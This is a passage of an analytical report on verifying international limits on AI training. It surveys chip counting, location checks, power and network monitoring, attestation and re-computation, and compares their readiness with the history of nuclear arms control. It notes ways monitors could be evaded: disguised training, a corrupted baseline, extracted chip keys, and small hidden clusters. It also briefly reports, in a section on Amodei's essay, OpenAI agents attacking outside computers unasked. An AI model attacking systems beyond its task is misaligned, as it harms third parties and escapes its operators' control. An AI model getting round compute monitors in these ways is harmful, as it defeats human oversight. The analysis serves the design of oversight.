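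Potter called it a "myth" that the time for a verifiable ban had passed, and thought an agreement could still remove MIRVs from land-based missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 settled for limiting the number of missiles with MIRVs. Some Soviet missile types had been flight-tested both with one warhead and with several, and the treaty counted every missile of those types as having several (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Satellites and other sensors could observe the tests and count the missiles, so nobody had to look inside them. This counting rule made a late tool useful again, though only for limiting weapons that an earlier agreement might have banned.

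### Two treaties and two hidden programmes

Nuclear safeguards were late by more than two decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but in practice its inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material and facilities that governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at other sites, which the IAEA discovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

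The discovery led governments to strengthen the system. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared as nuclear facilities. States have to agree to it separately, so the gap remains in countries that refuse.

The delay did less damage than one might expect. Baker finds that the older system repeatedly missed secret facilities, but that the programmes behind them all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. The safeguards were only part of the reason. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes years and large plants, and a war interrupted Iraq's programme. Nuclear weapons spread slowly enough that a tool arriving 27 years late still had most of its work to do.

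States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without waiting for a way to verify it. The convention forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. This is not unusual, since Wan and colleagues classified nearly 40% of their 128 agreements as having no oversight. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a large biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

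Governments therefore learned of serious cheating under both treaties at almost the same time. They strengthened nuclear safeguards within six years, but Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. Already having a nuclear inspectorate probably helped, because the IAEA had trained staff and legal agreements that governments could extend, whereas under the biological convention they had to start from nothing. Baker's finding that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones supports this explanation.

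However, biological weapons are also harder to verify. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, secret laboratories can be small, and companies worry about losing commercial secrets to inspectors. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the missing institution and how much from these difficulties. But they suggest that signing a treaty first and adding verification later is risky when nobody has the job of developing the verification methods.

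### When hiding improves faster than detection

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, models the race between hiding and finding nuclear weapons programmes. It gives one score to concealment technology, which helps a state build a bomb in secret, and another to detection technology, which helps others discover it. In 2025 concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50. Concealment then grows quickly and levels off towards a ceiling of 120, because even excellent design software cannot remove the need for materials. Detection improves in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis.

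The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the difference between the scores. It is a little over half when the scores are level and falls to about 10%, the model's assumed minimum, when the concealment score is much higher. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, or one attempt among them every 20 years on average.

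The paper compares three growth rates for concealment, which depend largely on how far AI replaces scarce expertise. It also tests a crash programme that raises detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and makes the sensors more discriminating. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. The first overtaking date comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its equations.

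| Initial doubling time of concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | after 6.3 years | 0.17 | almost 0 |
| 25 months | after 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | after 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

While detection is behind, about 0.05 attempts begin each year and 90% of them escape, so about 0.045 attempts per year go undetected. Multiplying this rate by the number of years detection is behind reproduces almost every result in the table. With the 25-month doubling time, the crash programme postpones the overtaking date from 4.4 years to 7.2. With the 7-month doubling time, the delay is only about four months, because concealment has reached 105 by the second upgrade in year three, and that upgrade raises detection to just 72.

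In another version, states try up to four times as often when concealment is far ahead. This makes little difference when concealment improves slowly. At the fastest rate, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, and the chance of at least one from 33% to 76%. The crash programme cuts the expected number to 0.90. Allison and Herzog conclude that at such speeds governments would gain more by restraining the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

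They also say that when growth is steep, an upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than an upgrade twice as large. Their equations support this for the fastest case, but moving the first ordinary upgrade from year three to year one keeps detection ahead for only about seven more weeks. With the 25-month doubling time, the equations give the opposite result. Doubling that upgrade keeps detection ahead for about six more months, while moving it to year one adds no time, because detection is still ahead in year three. An earlier upgrade helps only if concealment would have overtaken detection before the later one arrived.

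Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Nobody has measured either score, and the results depend heavily on how strongly states respond to a chance to cheat. The model leaves out treaties and policy windows, so it covers spread and the harder task but not the loss of political will. Like the simple model above, it implies that a late tool is worth little when the activity changes fast, but both models assume rapid growth, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

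### What a late tool can still do

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and no monitoring system stopped it. But *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) points out that seismologists could follow the programme from abroad, even though North Korea is one of the most secretive countries.

This evidence helped other governments respond. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the first test. Seismic records also let outsiders check North Korea's claims. When it announced a hydrogen bomb in January 2016, the signal was about the same size as that of its 2013 test, so analysts had good reason to doubt that a full thermonuclear weapon had worked. The test of September 2017 produced a much larger signal, and analysts took the claim of a hydrogen bomb more seriously. Governments planning their defences need to know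 which claims are true, with or without a treaty in force.

A late tool can also support a narrower agreement. Cohen, writing for the RAND Corporation, thought a ban on MIRVs would be hard to enforce. He noted that seismologists could by then reliably detect the tests that mattered for developing the warheads, and proposed limiting those tests instead. The threshold treaty of 1974 took a similar approach.

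If a treaty becomes politically possible again, negotiators with a working tool can move quickly, as they did on the full test ban in the 1990s. Someone has to pay for the tool until then. This is easier for seismic networks because governments and scientists also want them for studying earthquakes.

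## How far are AI verification tools from being ready?

No treaty limits the training of AI models, so engineers have to guess what a future verifier would need to check. Most proposals focus on compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the amount of computation those chips do. Inspectors can count chips, while data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

### What a verifier would have to check

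Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer questions. An agreement could forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at about 40% of its top speed, so 10,000 of them reach 10²⁵ in about a month.

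To check such a limit, governments would want to know where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a declared run is what its operator claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. A declared run leaves records that a verifier can test. To rule out an undeclared run, the verifier has to account for every known chip's computing time and be confident that nobody has hidden a large group of chips.

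*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on four levels of readiness. Mechanisms at the top level exist as working prototypes or products. Those at the second need engineering but no basic research, those at the third have no working prototype, and those at the last are speculative. The table compares some of these ratings with estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

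| Tool | Rating by Ansari | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Deployable now | Could start immediately, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Registry of chips | Needs engineering | |
| Location checks by signal delay | Need engineering; tamper-resistant versions need research | |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; picking out AI work needs engineering | |
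| Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | No single rating | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Commercial versions need engineering; treaty-grade versions need research | Existing features might allow a rapid rollout (Harack and colleagues) |
| Operation counters built into new chips | Need research | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread (cited by Ansari) |
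| Training logs and re-computation | Need research | Years of research for most approaches (Scher and Thiergart) |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

### Counting and locating chips

The simplest tool is an inventory. The operator lists its chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares this with the lists of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency. She rates chip inventories a poor prospect for now because no international body has the power to demand them. She is more hopeful about a public database, which researchers could start compiling from news reports, patents and shipping records without anyone's permission.

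The research organisation Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the data centres in Epoch's catalogue hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

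New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a monitored data centre.

Once a chip is installed, a verifier can check its location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to a message. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent came from at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks add delays. Several servers can narrow down the position, much as several seismic stations locate an earthquake. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends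 on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

Nvidia was piloting commercial software that tracks the location of its chips in December 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). TechInformed reports that customers install the software themselves and that Nvidia planned to enable the location feature first on its newest Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the software as an optional service for monitoring the health of a fleet of chips. Operators have to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, so a smuggler can leave it off. The pilot is evidence that the measurement works in ordinary data centres, but a treaty would need a version that an unwilling operator could not avoid.

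### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by spotting the centres' cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

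Smaller facilities look much more ordinary. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four is too few to establish exactly where detection fails.

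Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 therefore multiplies the number of data centres to check by between 8 and 90. Seismologists similarly had to pick out small bombs from a much larger number of small earthquakes. Power records also include cryptocurrency mines and factories that run day and night.

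These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that observers could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research suggests. Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than rely on finding hidden sites.

### Monitoring a known data centre

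If inspectors know where the chips are, they can attach sensors to them. Chips draw electricity in different patterns during training and inference, and in laboratory studies, software has learned to tell the two apart. Two 2026 studies reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell sharply, in one study to 43%, for some disguised training that the software had not learned to recognise.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in November, reports a trial of a different approach. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program was trained only on permitted activity, here inference and idling, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged anything that did not resemble that activity, including at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the training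 was disguised in any of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

False alarms could be a problem at a larger scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that performed the same way, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and a real system would probably combine readings from many chips. American negotiators had the same difficulty in 1959, when every unexplained earthquake seemed to require an inspection.

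Network monitoring relies on the fact that the results of a training run have to leave the data centre to be useful elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that intercept all traffic in and out and compute a hash of it, a short string that changes if the data changes but doesn't let the verifier reconstruct the data. The operator keeps the original data, and the verifier can later ask to have any part of it checked against the hash in a secure facility.

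The verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are.

Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would work only if inspectors were sure that no other connection leaves the building, and it could not stop an operator from carrying out a hidden run and using the results inside the building.

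### Checking a declared run

A tamper-evident log records how a model was made. During training, the system regularly saves the weights, hashes them, and stores the signed hashes where the operator cannot alter them. *AIBoMGen*, a January 2026 proof of concept, does this for the data, settings and finished model. So far it supports only fairly simple tasks on tables and images, which are far simpler than training the largest language models. Such a log can show that nobody has changed the record since the system made it, but a false entry made at the start would still carry a valid signature.

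Attestation by secure hardware addresses part of that problem. The chip signs a statement about what software it is running, using a key the manufacturer installed. The H100 already has this feature, which Nvidia built to keep cloud customers' data private. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout on leading chips. Ansari is more cautious because the version he reviewed did not work across several chips at once, while large training runs use thousands. It also does not protect against physical attacks on the chip, and under a treaty the suspected cheat would have the chips in its own building.

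The two assessments conflict less than they seem to because they consider different conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors have examined the hardware and continue to watch it, which would make physical attacks much harder. Ansari asks how well the chips would resist an attack without that protection. Attestation could therefore be useful quite soon to governments that accept inspectors, but governments that refuse them could have to wait much longer.

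Partial re-computation tests whether the log is true. The verifier chooses parts of the declared run and repeats the calculation from the saved weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that runs these checks inside secure hardware. Matching hashes show that the data are the originals, and matching results show that the operator did the declared computation. Rounding can make the results differ slightly if the verifier's hardware or software differs from the operator's, so the method allows small differences. The verifier can check each block separately, so several machines can share the work.

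Rival states in a dispute have to settle who owns the computers used for verification. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure together, so that neither can see the other's models. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Re-computation also can't detect work that the operator left out of the log. To find that work, the verifier has to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than the 6.9 million that a banned run of 10²⁵ operations needs. If the verifier can account for 95% of those hours, 360,000 remain, about a twentieth of what that run would take.

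### Why the estimates conflict

Harack and colleagues say that governments could not verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. The estimate that Ansari cites for counters on new chips totals five and a half to eight years. The estimates differ mostly because of the hardware that has to be built. Devices outside the chip can use older, simpler components, and operators can add them to existing data centres. A new feature on the chip requires a new generation of chips, which then has to replace the old ones.

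Some of the estimates also cover only the time to a prototype, while others cover the time until the tool is in wide use. In seismology, the gap between prototype and wide use was large. Even a short estimate means little if nobody starts the work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years, then fit it beside existing AI chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still listed this family of devices as having no working prototype. Its designers say that strong protection against physical attack could itself take several years.

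Some methods need no new technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews close to ready. Nobody knows, however, how well those programmes and interviews would work against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty. If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can check that it has been switched off, which is reliable but also stops all permitted work.

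### How fast the target is moving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model fails more than half the time. That length rose from about one hour for a model released in February 2025 to at least 16 hours for one that METR tested in March 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months. Even if it doubled only every four months, task length would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months that engineers would need, at best, to develop a new on-chip counter. METR warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so it is unclear how closely the newest models follow the trend.

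Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is close to its average pace since late 2024, which suggests steady progress without the recent acceleration that some of the task-length estimates imply. According to Ansari, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months.

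Growth in the number of unmonitored chips and improvements in what developers can do with each one threaten verification more directly than faster models do. A faster model does not by itself make a current sensor or a network tap obsolete.

### Old chips and smaller runs

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip carries a verification mechanism. Half the stock would have the mechanism after one year, and three quarters would have it after two. The remaining quarter would be the entire original stock, or 20.2 million chips if we start from Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The number without the mechanism falls only when owners retire those chips or fit them with external devices.

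Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, coverage after two years would be 81% of computing power instead of 75%.

The calculation starts when the mechanism is ready, but the number of uncovered chips grows until then. If chips keep doubling yearly, there would be about 57 million uncovered chips after an 18-month development project and about 323 million after a four-year one. Growth may well slow before then, but uncovered chips would still accumulate during development. Devices that engineers can add to old chips therefore deserve priority, even if mechanisms built into new chips would eventually be stronger.

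Governments may also lose their ability to require a mechanism on every new chip. They could do so now through a handful of manufacturers. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay this concentrated, partly because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and that the mechanisms may take about as long to develop as the opportunity lasts.

In the second calculation, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so after three years developers need one twenty-seventh as much. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10²³, far below a limit still set at 10²⁵.

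The assumption of a threefold yearly improvement is close to a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts that factor anywhere from 6 to almost 150, so a negotiator could not know in advance how quickly a limit would go out of date.

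The effect on the earlier examples is large.

| | Today | After three years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same capability | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| H100s needed to finish in a month | 10,000 | about 370 |
| Time needed with 10,000 H100s | 29 days | about 1 day |
| Chip-hours needed | 6.9 million | about 260,000 |

A group of 370 chips is well below the size that satellites can reliably find. The run would also fit within the 360,000 chip-hours that the verifier could not account for in a single month. A system that accounts for 95% of chip time would be good enough today but inadequate in three years, even if it still worked just as well.

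Governments could respond by lowering the limit. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could be trained below the monitoring level in a little over six years. But a low limit means inspectors have to watch far more people doing harmless work.

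How much gains in training efficiency matter for verification depends on what governments fear. If they want to stop anyone from building a model that can help make a biological weapon, the dangerous level of capability stays fixed, and efficiency gains steadily let smaller groups reach it. If they mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, the largest training runs may remain the ones to watch, because the leading developers benefit from the same gains.

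### How AI training differs from a nuclear test

An underground nuclear test is over in a fraction of a second and sends waves through the Earth to instruments in other countries. A training run can last for weeks, but it produces no comparable signal that a distant observer can record and identify. Because a run takes longer, inspectors could discover a banned one and stop it before it produces a finished model, while seismologists learn of a nuclear test only after it has succeeded or failed.

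The physics of explosions also stays the same, so a method that identified tests in 1971 was still useful in 1996, and more data had improved it. But engineers who monitor AI have to expect new chips and training methods every year or two, and may have to record the patterns of permitted work again each time. Kimpson lists the stability of these patterns over time as a question that earlier work left open.

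Legitimate uses make AI harder to verify than nuclear testing. Few people had a peaceful reason to explode a nuclear device underground, so identifying an explosion was nearly enough to establish a violation. The same AI chips can serve a hospital, train a permitted model or train a banned one. Inspectors therefore need to learn what the chips are doing, which can expose trade and military secrets. Those secrets often belong to private companies, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which it describes as a project led by governments. Hashes and neutral data centres are attempts to let inspectors check how chips are used without exposing those secrets.

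A finished model is also a file, so anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas each extra bomb requires more plutonium or enriched uranium. If a verifier discovers a banned run a month after it ended, closing the data centre may achieve nothing. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave a closely monitored site. This would have to happen before the first copy leaves, and no one can recall weights that a developer has already published.

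Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. They can let it compute for longer on each question, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or adjust a model with a little further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Ansari finds that nobody has yet worked out a full framework for governing inference compute. Kimpson's monitor treats inference as permitted work, so it would raise no alarm if a model became more dangerous by computing for longer.

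## What would keep AI verification from coming too late?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reports that the labs want a way to verify that everyone is slowing down together, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less cautious rival.

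In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is starting to help build its own successors, and pointed to the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers without being asked. He wants every leading company to give independent evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits on how fast AI advances, and their governments to try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

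On 25 September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the US statement calls the technology "super intelligence". Four days later six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and neither announcement set a limit on training.

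### Paying for tools before there is a treaty

Project Vela began only after the Geneva talks had run into trouble, and it produced its best early result just too late for the 1963 treaty. American reconnaissance satellites were ready before the missile talks because the United States already wanted them for other reasons. The comparison suggests that spending on AI verification should start early, especially on tools that someone already wants for another purpose.

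In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a programme of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would provide hardware for trials, run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. DARPA, whose predecessor paid for Vela, would start its own research programme. IFP also asked for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, only part of which would go to verification. Vela spent about $20 million a year, in 1960s dollars, on seismology alone.

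Research can also make agreement harder, as Albert Latter's theory of decoupling did. Researchers who look for ways to cheat an AI monitor will find some. But Latter's theory was more damaging because it reached the negotiators in 1959, when each side already had a position to defend and nobody had measured the effect. If scientists had studied cavities before the talks began, the negotiators could have argued from measurements instead of a theoretical factor of 300.

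Tools that no treaty requires are hard to fund. IFP therefore favours measures that would be useful even if the risks of automated AI research turn out to be small. Chip tracking meets this test because governments already want to stop smuggling. But commercial customers only need a tracker that works when the chip's owner cooperates, so companies have little reason to pay for the extra protection a treaty would require against owners who try to defeat it. Public money would be most useful for funding that protection.

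### Starting with a small system

In 2023, Baker made an early case for building an incomplete system. He went through the main obstacles to verifying AI treaties and asked whether states had overcome similar ones in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states had agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers had even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His rough calculations suggested that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear inspections states already accept.

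Baker concluded that the problem would be manageable if engineers developed affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and states built a limited system with the authority to expand quickly. He proposed starting with a limited system because all the strongest nuclear verification systems had followed weaker ones. For example, nuclear safeguards covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

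Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to such a system so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them and that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. Baker's idea also requires authority, which the evaluators lack because companies admit them voluntarily. In September, Amodei argued that because laws take time, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He now proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. Even a legal requirement would not oblige China to trust evaluators chosen in the United States.

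The nuclear record also gives reasons to worry about starting with a small verification system. Governments strengthened nuclear safeguards only after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, and the system survived that mistake because nuclear weapons spread slowly. A developer who got past a weak AI monitor, however, could copy the finished model before anyone fixed the monitor. A small system may also never grow, like the test-ban network, whose design cannot change until its treaty enters into force.

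Governments could reduce the risk of verification coming too late by writing provisions for broader inspections into the original agreement. For example, inspectors could gain access to more sites automatically if they found undeclared chips. States might refuse such a clause, but they are more likely to accept it before either side has a particular violation in mind.

### Joint trials in short cycles

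Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but warns that AI verification cannot take the two decades the group spent on its seismic system. The group held its first worldwide trial eight years after it was founded. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time. Between trials six months apart, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7, which engineers could plan for.

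Daley suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI labs, chip makers, cloud companies, security experts and independent scientists would measure what each verification tool detects, what else it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would not test tools for monitoring a treaty, but it would give technical experts on both sides a reason to meet.

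Political trouble can easily stop such work. The scientists planning joint seismic research in 1960 went home without filing a report after the U-2 affair. American and Chinese engineers would also be reluctant to open their best machines to each other. They could start with older chips and invented workloads, though this would show less about how the tools perform in the largest data centres.

A cheat might also learn from a trial how to defeat the monitor. Daley proposes giving the most sensitive work to a panel that has security clearance or that both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty without revealing the methods. This works only if both sides trust the panel to protect their information.

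### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's central argument is that better AI monitoring can reduce the range of agreements countries would accept. He imagines a treaty in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. To enforce the rule, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

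AI makes this problem worse because it can also be used to analyse the evidence. Even a series of simple statements that a lab has complied may reveal when it runs experiments. A rival could combine these statements with satellite images and data on electricity use, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. The rival could also store the data and reanalyse them later with better software, so the inspected country has to guess how much its rival will eventually learn.

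In the invented example below, the verifier needs a minimum number of records each month to be confident, and the host can safely release only so many.

| Analysis software | Records the verifier needs | Records the host can safely release | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Improved, reveals slightly more | 40 | 90 | Yes, with more room |
| Improved, reveals much more | 40 | 30 | No |

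Better software lets the verifier work with fewer records. This makes agreement easier if the software reveals only slightly more about everything else, but if it reveals much more, the host can no longer release even the smaller number of records.

Daley thinks domestic politics can turn this into a cycle. A host that fears spying releases less data, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host fear spying even more.

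His main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A sealed seismometer comes close to meeting this requirement, but an AI monitor that meets it would be harder to design. A hash can hide the content of a data centre's traffic, for example, but the timing and volume may still show when a lab is busy.

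Daley says it is still conjecture that filterability can work against a hostile state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer by combining what they learn with information from other sources.

He also gives no example of better monitoring ending a negotiation, so his argument shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is. The sensor at the missile factory gate in the 1980s is evidence that designers can sometimes improve monitoring without exposing much else. The risk seems greater for tools that examine what chips are doing than for tools that only count them.

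### Starting with what inspectors can check now

Governments could choose rules that they can verify with existing methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Most companies already keep extensive records of this kind. The inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, including limits on AI systems that do AI research without human direction.

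The inspectors would also learn nearly everything about the companies. The essay argues that states can steal those secrets anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and hackers can break in. But a government that knows its labs leak might improve their security, and it could still object to giving its rival a complete and reliable copy. The essay compares the plan to inspectors counting warheads at Russian and American bases, which is a much narrower task than reading a company's code. In the 1980s the United States dropped its demand for unlimited inspections once officials considered Soviet visits to American plants.

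Inspectors in known labs would not find hidden ones either. To find hidden labs, the essay relies on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. These methods should work better for new chips than for the millions of existing chips whose location is not public.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler rule for American companies. Each would have to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, to run models for outside customers, and another 25% for safety research open to scrutiny. Auditors would check the shares. At most 5% would remain for other work, but a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could still use 50,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days.

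An agreement based on present tools may also leave out the most important activity. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this risk to the 1963 treaty, which banned only the tests that countries could detect from a distance. The article says Amodei uses the SALT agreements as a model for limiting how fast AI can improve itself. It objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

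The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, and this was worthwhile even though underground testing continued. An early AI agreement should therefore cover something valuable on its own. According to the article, Amodei's proposals for China begin with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. Such a ban would be valuable but difficult to verify.

### Deciding in advance what counts as enough

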